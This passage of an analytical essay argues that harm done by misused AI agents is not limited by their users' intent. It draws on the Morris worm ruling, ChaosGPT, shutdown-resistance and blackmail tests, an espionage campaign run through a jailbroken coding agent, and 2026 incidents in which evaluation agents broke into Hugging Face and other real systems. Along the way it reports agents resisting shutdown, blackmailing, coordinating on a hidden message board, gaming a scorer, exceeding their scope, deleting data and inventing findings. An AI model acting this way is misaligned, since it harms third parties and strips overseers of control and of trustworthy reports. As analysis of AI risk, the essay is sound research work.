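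The appeal court had to decide whether the government must prove that Morris intended the damage or only the access. The 1986 statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents its use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" also covered the damage, but the court held that it covered only the access. The court found the punctuation inconclusive and looked at how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, whereas the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access alone. A House report that called the offence "malicious damage" supported Morris, but it didn't persuade the court. The court upheld his conviction, for which he had received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.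 Kerr, in the *New York University Law Review*, cites United States v. Sablan (1996) as a later case in which a defendant admitted the access, denied intending the damage, and lost.

The ruling makes Morris answerable for damage he may never have intended, and does not support the view that his intent limited the damage. Someone can therefore hold the shop owner responsible for the article without believing that the owner intended it or that the owner's intent limited what the agent would do.

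Congress later divided the crime of causing damage into three offences, now in Title 18, § 1030 of the U.S. Code: causing damage intentionally, causing it recklessly after an intentional break-in, and causing damage and loss after an intentional break-in, with no stated mental requirement for the damage. The maximum prison terms for a first offence are generally ten years, five years and one year, respectively. A person's state of mind about the damage thus affects the sentence even where it doesn't decide guilt.

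It is not obvious which of these would fit Morris. The Cornell commission found no evidence that he meant the worm to replicate uncontrollably, but accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* (1989) says the commission also found that he clearly should have known what would happen. The commission could not ask Morris whether he had ignored a danger he saw or had failed to see it, because he declined an interview on legal advice. The worm's design suggests something in between. He took two precautions against copies piling up, so he had seen that they might, but he got the rate wrong.

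### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an agent called ChaosGPT did far less harm than its instructions called for. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes how a user of Auto-GPT, a new open-source program that ran a language model in a loop, gave the agent goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that the user ran it in "continuous" mode despite a warning that it might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The underlying model was GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

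According to Futurism, ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and communicate with other agents. It searched for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then tried to enlist a second agent, which replied that it was only interested in peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick this agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching the web. Vice reported that its total effect on the world was two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

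If the user meant the instructions literally, they intended to kill everyone, and the total harm was far smaller. The claim that total harm won't exceed intent is therefore true in this case, but it is useless when a user wants as much harm as possible, because a limit set at everyone's death permits any smaller disaster.

It is also doubtful that this user intended any such thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that people cannot intend what they believe to be impossible. The user put a video of the experiment online and may have wanted only to entertain. In that case the user intended almost no harm, and an agent able to carry out the instructions would have done vastly more than the user intended. Measuring the limit by the user's words rather than by the user's actual intention gives a very different result for ChaosGPT, though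 it makes little difference when someone asks for a dozen reviews.

ChaosGPT did so little harm because it wasn't capable of more, and agents have improved a great deal since. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on its hardest security tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late that autumn. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) judged that agents rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the newest models were outpacing the tests. MIT Horizon's *Recent Developments* (2026) recounts that the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems that month worked there for days before either company noticed. This evidence doesn't show that an agent could carry out ChaosGPT's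 instructions today, but a user who types in something terrible as a joke can no longer count on the agent being too incompetent to do any damage.

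## The argument that installed resistance is only misuse

Someone who calls the article about the bookkeeper plain misuse needs a reason to expect an agent's harm to stay within its user's aims. One argument offers a reason in four steps:

1. The agent resists oversight only because a human told it to.
2. It then pursues the goal that this human gave it.
3. So its harm reaches no further than the human's aims.
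4. So defences against misuse are the right response, and a sufficient one.

The argument has considerable merit. The shop owner wrote the line about accepting no interruption, and anyone can read it in the persona. That line explains the agent's resistance without any theory about hidden goals. Finding the user, closing the account and taking down the posts are also familiar remedies.

### Who holds which part

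The four steps are a reconstruction, since different people defend different parts. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose came close to the first step in an essay that Byrnes (2023) discusses in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argued that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI, in answer to people who take successful jailbreaks as proof that AI is hard to control. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks objected that the developer had wanted a model that never writes anything racist, whatever the input, and that a little pressure was enough to make the model do so. He took this to mean that the developer had failed at alignment, even though the attacker had succeeded. Another commenter replied that a human still has to carry out the jailbreak, so humans keep control of the model.

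A jailbroken chatbot can be aligned with its user and misaligned with its developer, so both sides can be right about it. But a chatbot's user sees each answer before acting on it, whereas the shop owner gave one set of instructions and went back to work. The owner's control over the start of the campaign is therefore weaker evidence of control over the rest of the week.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar come closest to the fourth step in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They argue that jailbreaks don't happen by accident, so chatbot developers can fairly disclaim some responsibility for what follows. Safety training protects ordinary users from nasty surprises and deters casual troublemakers, but it does little against anyone who can write code or has a small budget, because such people can get a model without safeguards. So society has to prepare for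 malicious people with capable models anyway. They add in a footnote that there is no reason to think a rogue AI will ever be more capable than people who use AI to do harm, so it doesn't matter whether alignment would stop one.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they argue that the main defences should lie downstream of the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI.

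That version of the fourth step does not depend on the third. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether or not the user wanted it sent, so downstream defences could be worth having even if agents often exceed their users' aims. They also define misalignment as an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user, where, unlike in misuse, no user has bad intentions. The shop owner has bad intentions, so on this definition the article cannot be misalignment, whatever the agent did.

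They also give a reason to doubt that agents will badly misread their instructions. An organisation tries out a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, and would reject a robot at that stage if it robbed a shop because someone asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible". This is a sensible point about organisations, but the shop owner never got to test the robot, and any testing the developer did with the model's safeguards in place is a poor guide to how it behaves without them. Narayanan and colleagues conceded in the earlier essay that alignment would matter more as AI systems gained autonomy.

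### Why models resist shutdown

The best experimental support for the first step comes from a dispute over a shutdown test. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team, which studies the causes of models' behaviour, rebuilt the test in 2025 to find out why they did so.

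Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately, so a run in which it first tried to save its work counted as non-compliant. They ran each version 1,000 times.

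| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model so that a newer one can replace it | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting the answers | 100% |

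OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. In the second version, 16% of runs failed. In some of these the model tried to tamper with the shutdown program, and in others it only looked around. In every failed run, the model mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its written reasoning. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. They described the danger as accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm, rather than misalignment.

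Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The team expected that some resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test. Palisade's own attempt to clarify the instructions had reduced the resistance without eliminating it, and when DeepMind tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than DeepMind's. In 33% of the failed runs in the first version, and 89% in the second, the model's reasoning also considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

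These results support the first step less than they seem to. Nobody told Gemini to resist in any version, and in the second version it was told not to. It resisted because it had maths problems to finish. A defender can widen the first step to say that agents resist only because of something a human told them, including the task itself. But the wider claim also covers resistance that the user neither asked for nor expected, so a user who never installed any resistance could still encounter it.

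The shop owner's case is easier for the defender. One clear sentence about priorities raised compliance to 100%, and the owner wrote a sentence telling the agent to resist. If instructions can raise compliance that much, they can probably also lower it a lot, though DeepMind did not test any model with orders to resist.

In the comments below the study, one reader argued that the model had reasoned that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. Avoiding shutdown was then an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another. The reader argued that an explicit instruction outweighed this reasoning without removing it, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every unwelcome act that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow kind of instrumental reasoning, about this task in this situation, but gave no evidence of a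 general tendency to avoid shutdown. The reader answered that the narrow kind was what worried them, because the same reasoning applies to a great many tasks.

The two sides disagree mostly about what future models will do. Both accept that Gemini resisted for the sake of the task, which shows that a model can resist without a persona that calls for it.

### A replication with blackmail

Researchers on an internet forum later asked whether the same explanation applied to a more alarming set of tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* had reported that models from every developer it tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The models often did so even when directly told not to. Anthropic had seen no evidence of this in real deployments.

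The forum researchers took Anthropic's published code and ran five models through three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 4.1. Each faced every scenario with one of four assigned goals or with none, ten times per combination, which makes 750 runs for each version of the instructions. The versions were:

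- the original instructions
- repeated warnings not to harm people
- a statement that this was an evaluation, which the model had to acknowledge before answering
- warnings combined with a threat of shutdown for harmful behaviour
- an explicit ranking of the model's goals, in three increasingly strict forms.

Warnings and threats did little. The rankings worked better, and more specific ones worked better still, but some harmful behaviour remained. The researchers believed further changes could eliminate it.

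This partly fits DeepMind's explanation. "Do not harm people" is clear, but it doesn't specify what a model should do when the rule conflicts with its task, and a ranking does. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, even under the original instructions, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did worst. All the models were given the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the difference, which the researchers credited to the developers' training. Gemini did much better once the strictest ranking also included an instruction not to rationalise causing harm. That instruction corrects a habit of the model rather than just removing an ambiguity.

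The model's goal also made little difference to its behaviour. Models used even an irrelevant goal to justify the harmful act. Claude's reasoning often showed that it recognised the test, which may partly explain its clean record. But telling the models that they were being evaluated improved their behaviour only slightly.

All these situations were artificial. CSIS emphasises that researchers deliberately introduce the conflicts and the chances to escape oversight, and it calls the results "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and what it did to hide this. In 25 incidents the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes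 routine monitoring could have caught them all.

In some 2026 tests, models also resisted without anyone having asked them to. Anthropic and Fortune (2026) describe cases in which models defied users to protect other models.

The word "only" in the first step is therefore too strong for agents in general. A defender could narrow the claim to agents like the shop owner's, whose user did install resistance, and plausibly argue that the instruction is the main cause there. But the tests on models that had no such line in their persona suggest that deleting it might not remove all of the resistance.

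### An agent that served its users

The best support for the second and third steps is a spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Each task looked legitimate on its own, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

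Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that humans supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

So the agent had a great deal of autonomy and no working safeguard against the operation. Anthropic describes no damage that the operators did not want, as we would expect if the third step is right.

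But in their few minutes, the operators chose the targets and approved the move from looking around to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of what to steal. These approvals may have done as much as the operators' intentions to keep the agent on course, and the shop owner had no similar checks. As far as the report shows, GTG-1002 also didn't tell the agent to resist its own operators, who wanted it to come back and ask.

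Spies also have broad aims. Inside a network, the agent decided for itself which systems to search and which data looked valuable. Because the spies wanted anything worth having, even a database they had never heard of fell within their aims. The shop owner wanted to hurt one particular business, so the bookkeeper did not fall within the owner's aims in the same way.

The agent also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Nobody outside the group suffered more because of this, but the operators' intentions did not fully determine what the agent produced. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so an unwanted side effect in a victim's network might not have appeared in its evidence.

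Defences against misuse did eventually work. The sustained activity exposed the operation, and over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. It could do this because it hosted the model.

### Familiar attacks, done faster

A year later, on 24 November, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), an assessment that also fits the argument. As Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

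The software was quicker and more thorough than human attackers working without it, and it cost little to run. But the NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and it said the software gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that this could change. Its annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

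The NCSC's account is good evidence for part of the fourth step, since fixing a security weakness stops an agent that relies on it, whatever the agent was after. It is much weaker evidence for the third step, because the NCSC was describing how attackers get in and what tools they use. A company that loses its customer records can rarely tell whether the attacker wanted all of them or only a few.

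Speed can even count against the third step, because a faster agent using only familiar methods does more unintended damage before its user notices.

The assessment also reflected what ordinary attackers had at the time. A week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Such a model could still serve its user faithfully, but "no new capability" describes the autumn of 2026, and the argument requires a premise that will stay true of stronger agents.

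### From who started it to how far it goes

Suppose the first two steps are true of the shop owner's agent, so that it resists because the owner told it to, and everything it does is an attempt to discredit the rival. The third step still doesn't follow, because the first two establish why the agent resists and what it is trying to achieve, but not how much damage it will do on the way, or to whom.

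Experiments with ordinary agent failures show that the cause of a harm can be a poor guide to its extent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline and pairs it with a control that is identical except for the one factor blamed for the harm. The system reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. In tests of agents that used five current models, between 18% and 33% of runs repeated the original error, and harm was rare once the blamed factor was gone.

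The comparison with the control is good evidence that the blamed factor caused the harm. Yet even with that factor present, 67% to 82% of runs did not include the mistake, so knowing the cause of an incident was not enough to predict whether a given run would end badly. Most of the incidents that did real-world harm involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models.

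These agents were not jailbroken and their users were not malicious, so the percentages don't measure what happens in smear campaigns. But if a well-meaning instruction does not keep an agent away from ordinary hazards, there is no obvious reason to expect that of a malicious one like the shop owner's, which included no warning about bookkeepers.

### Accepting the risk

A defender can reply that the owner chose more than just the dozen reviews. Anyone who strips out an agent's safeguards and tells it not to stop knows that it may do something worse than they intend. By going ahead, they accept that risk and can't complain afterwards that the result wasn't part of the plan.

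This argument is persuasive as a claim about blame. The court held Morris answerable for damage he may not have intended, even though he had taken precautions, whereas the owner removed some. In a forum discussion of the post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places harm that is negligent but unintended between accident and misuse. Another points out that people can call something an accident and still assign blame for it, as they do with the Boeing 737 MAX. The article about the bookkeeper belongs at least in the category between accident and misuse, and a court might well treat it as worse.

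The risk a user accepts doesn't determine how much harm the agent does. Suppose two shopkeepers in different towns copy the same persona, give the same instructions to the same model and load the same 300 dollars, each knowing equally well that something could go wrong. Both agents post twelve reviews, but the second also ruins a bookkeeper. The shopkeepers may be equally reckless, but because they accepted the same risk, their acceptance can't explain why one of them caused far more harm.

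Similarly, someone who signs a blank cheque may owe whatever amount the holder writes in, even if they expected a smaller one. If anything limits the loss, it is the account balance. For an agent, the equivalent limits are its budget, its access and other people's ability to stop it, none of which depends on what the user intended.

The defender could insist that a user's aims include any risk the user accepts. The third step would then be true of the article, but it would also be true if the agent had emptied the bookkeeper's bank account or shut down a hospital. A claim that fits every outcome gives no reason to expect the harm to be small, so it cannot support the conclusion that defences against misuse are enough.

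Blame can still reduce harm indirectly. If shopkeepers knew they would have to pay for everything their agents did, some would leave the safeguards in place, and others would set a smaller budget or check more than once a week. But blame only helps by changing decisions people make while they can still influence the agent, and it only affects people who expect their victims to find them. The user behind MJ Rathbun came forward voluntarily and anonymously.

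## Harmful means that the user never chose

An agent can do unintended harm while pursuing exactly the goal its user set. The user leaves the method to the agent, which may choose one that the user never considered and would have forbidden. The article about the bookkeeper could have come about this way. People who read that a shop's bookkeeper is a crook will think less of the shop, so the article helps discredit the rival, and the owner's instructions did not rule it out.

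### Instrumental goals

The shop owner's agent needs accounts to post reviews, and it needs more email addresses to open more accounts. These are instrumental goals, which the agent pursues for the sake of the reviews although the owner never mentioned them. Some instrumental goals, such as getting money, information, access to computer systems and time to work, help with almost any task, harmful or not. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, and some expect capable agents to seek them whatever their users ask for.

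An agent can use harmful means that its user never chose even if it has no ambitions of its own. In Google DeepMind's shutdown study, Gemini avoided a shutdown because it had maths problems to finish.

A simple model gives the chance that an agent's most effective plan is one its user never thought of. Suppose the user has thought of k of the n plans the agent can carry out. If every plan is equally likely to be the most effective, the chance is (n − k)/n. But users probably think of good plans first, so suppose instead that each of the user's plans is w times as likely to be the most effective as each of the others. The chance is then (n − k)/(n − k + wk). The table uses k = 5.

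| Plans the agent can carry out | Plans the user thought of | Chance that the best plan is new to the user (w = 1) | The same, if the user's plans are ten times as promising (w = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 9% |
| 50 | 5 | 90% | 47% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.9% | 99% |

The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. Giving the agent more skill and more tools increases n without expanding what the user can imagine, and good judgement by the user only delays the effect. A jailbreak also increases n, because refusals normally rule out some plans.

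A plan that is new to the user can be harmless. The shop owner's agent might discover that an honest price comparison draws away more customers than any lie. If one new plan in ten would hurt somebody the user did not want to hurt, the chance of such harm in the bottom row is about 10%, not 99%. But one in ten may be too low for the plans the agent ranks highest. An agent that ranks plans only by how well they serve the goal gives no weight to harms the goal doesn't mention, so it may choose to steal a password because that is often quicker than asking for one.

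Real agents try a plausible plan, and if it fails they try another, rather than comparing thousands of plans. They are therefore most likely to use unusual methods after the ordinary ones have failed, which matters a lot in the incidents of 2026.

### Trial runs on real people

A thought experiment posted on an internet forum and set in 2028 gives an extreme example. A terrorist group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It obtains a model without working safeguards and tells it to develop a plan, keep the project secret, and present the plan before carrying it out. The agent proposes kidnapping an official but is unsure that this would work, so it arranges a trial run. It hires a cab company, forges emails to lure an arbitrarily chosen person, and tells the people it hires that they are helping with a surprise birthday party. The victim ends up locked in a rented room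 with a disabled phone.

The agent then reports that the plan is feasible. The group, which does not know about the trial, decides the plan is too risky, shuts the agent down and erases its logs. Nobody now knows the victim is in the room, without food or water.

The case has been called an "accident during misuse". It was misuse because the group was planning a serious crime, and the agent lied to its contractors because the group had demanded secrecy. It was also an accident because the group did not choose the victim or the trial, and in the end it decided to kidnap nobody. The group's intentions therefore did not limit the scope or the total of the harm. The group could easily stop the agent, but by then stopping it did not help the victim, and erasing the logs destroyed the only record of where the victim was.

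The trial served the instrumental goal of finding out whether the plan would work. The group had insisted on approving the plan first, but the agent got round this, apparently without intending to disobey, by treating the trial as part of the planning. The author compares the agent to an over-enthusiastic underling, and points out that people want the same initiative from an assistant that really is organising a surprise party.

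It is reasonable to doubt this invented case, since an agent able to organise a kidnapping would presumably understand that people who ask to see a plan first do not want anyone kidnapped in the meantime. In August 2026, however, an agent did much the same thing on a tiny scale.

Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for an Australian gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent tested a flaw in the booking system by removing the stranger in first place. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) reproduces part of the exchange, in which the agent told Andrew, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." Information Age reports that Andrew asked the agent to undo the removal, but it could not.

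Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it to a stranger. The Australian government's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), classed the case under specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew's good intentions did little to limit the harm. The stranger lost only a place in a queue because the system the agent was working in controlled nothing more important than gym classes.

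An unrequested step is not always a failure. According to PBS, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions did not explicitly set out. By that standard, useful agents go rogue constantly, because people use them to fill in steps they haven't spelled out. The step in Andrew's case was a problem because it hurt someone and Andrew would presumably have refused it if the agent had asked.

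### Whether harmful work makes a model worse

In a 2023 forum essay, a researcher argues that the user's bad purpose affects how the agent picks its means, because harmful tasks push a model towards more aggressive behaviour in general. The discussion so far has not assumed any such effect.

The essay's argument is about unwanted drives. A drive is a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes towards some outcome, and it is unwanted if nobody built it in and it has bad results. An early Microsoft chatbot known as Sydney showed a drive in 2023 when it insisted to a user that the year was 2022 and tried to manipulate the user into agreeing. Merely getting the date wrong would not have shown one. Most drives are likely to limit themselves, as thirst does, because a model dominated by one drive would do badly in varied training. But further training on a narrow task can remove the limit if acting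 on the drive is always rewarded there.

People who misuse AI may give it narrow tasks of this kind. The essay uses the example of North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony. If the attackers had used an AI system, it might have developed a general drive to infect new targets and copy itself, and the damage could have spread far beyond Sony. The author adds that people who misuse AI are likely to take fewer precautions, and expects some of the largest risks to come from misuse and misalignment combined.

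The argument is more convincing for attackers who retrain a model on attacks than for the shop owner. Retraining changes the model's weights, and training is known to shape habits. The shop owner only jailbroke a model, which does not change its weights, so a week of writing smears would not give it a lasting tendency to write them. At most, the agent's record of its earlier actions would influence its later ones. The essay offers no experiment on either possibility, but investigations of two groups of incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on both.

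### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI told the agents to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the task. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another.

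About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model, among other things, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the most the models could do. According to its technical report, it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work and left out the standing instructions that its commercial agents receive. It could have gone further by using "helpful-only" models, which a developer trains to comply with every request, but Wijk and colleagues understood that neither model was of this kind.

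Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Stuck agents began to look for other ways to pass. Some noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, and they turned it into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, and one agent issued hundreds of assignments to others. They also got onto the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed.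 About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check which flaw they had used, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The harmful plan looked promising to them because they were wrong about the scorer, even though a more effective plan was available. A user therefore can't count on an agent to avoid a harmful method just because it is pointless.

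### What happened to the third parties

OpenAI's technical report lists the damage. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied some private data to public pages. They altered one of Hugging Face's private repositories, but the change never reached a released product. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen material in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

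Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do. That is consistent with OpenAI's view that the agents had no malicious aim. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in regardless of the agents' aim.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were going too far. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but gave reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it." In a case OpenAI describes, an agent held back because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

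A few agents refused to take part, and some that took part still had scruples about particular actions. One agent, working from a computer it had no right to use, asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, the manipulation of people to get into a system, and the first agent complied. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did. Their search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

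OpenAI staff took a long time to understand what was happening. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

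Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It did not realise that the attackers were probably its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its own systems. The agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier. A large share of them had already stopped, all at once, early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended their runs, because so many stopped together and the agents had not discussed a moment when many of them would run out of budget.

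### How far the evidence goes

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts independently of OpenAI. Their account differs from the company's in emphasis. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues found that agents were more interested in the scorer. An AI system sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The categories overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail.

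In the same sample, 66 agents showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, as the idea of convergent instrumental goals would predict. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working out what would help their own task and began collecting whatever might be "instrumentally useful" to the group.

The incident is an imperfect example of an agent keeping its user's goal. Most of the agents were trying to pass the test, though not in the way OpenAI wanted. But some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that other agents could learn from the results. One of them still had a very large budget and hesitated, but after others urged it on, it concluded "Sacrifice rational". By then it was pursuing a goal it had picked up from the other agents.

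The inquiry had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover, from 26 June to 13 July, and the seven questions they agreed on left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that, apart from exceptions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that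 this affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

All that is known about training therefore comes from OpenAI. The company describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which strengthened the habit. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the site had no function for this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time itself. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

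This supports part of the 2023 argument about drives, since training that rewards forbidden methods seems to make a model more likely to use them elsewhere. But copying a software library is an ordinary task, so a model can apparently develop this tendency before any malicious user has access to it.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can do harm that nobody asked for. Nobody had jailbroken these agents, and nobody at OpenAI, which was both their developer and their user, wished Hugging Face any harm. The incident is weaker evidence about the effect of removing safeguards, because no second group of agents did the same tasks with the safeguards on. OpenAI later ran a comparison of that sort and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the standing instructions and surrounding software of a commercial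 product. So something missing in July did matter. But the comparison changed what surrounds the model, whereas a jailbreak makes the model drop safeguards it learned in training, and the two may have different effects.

### The incidents at Anthropic

Other disclosures soon followed OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and it published a longer assessment in September. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercises had left a connection open. As at OpenAI, the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

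The most worrying case, involving Claude Mythos 5, illustrates instrumental goals. The model had to break into a fictional company, so it planned to publish malicious software in a public code library, expecting the company to install it. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service instead. Fifteen outside machines installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

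Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account.

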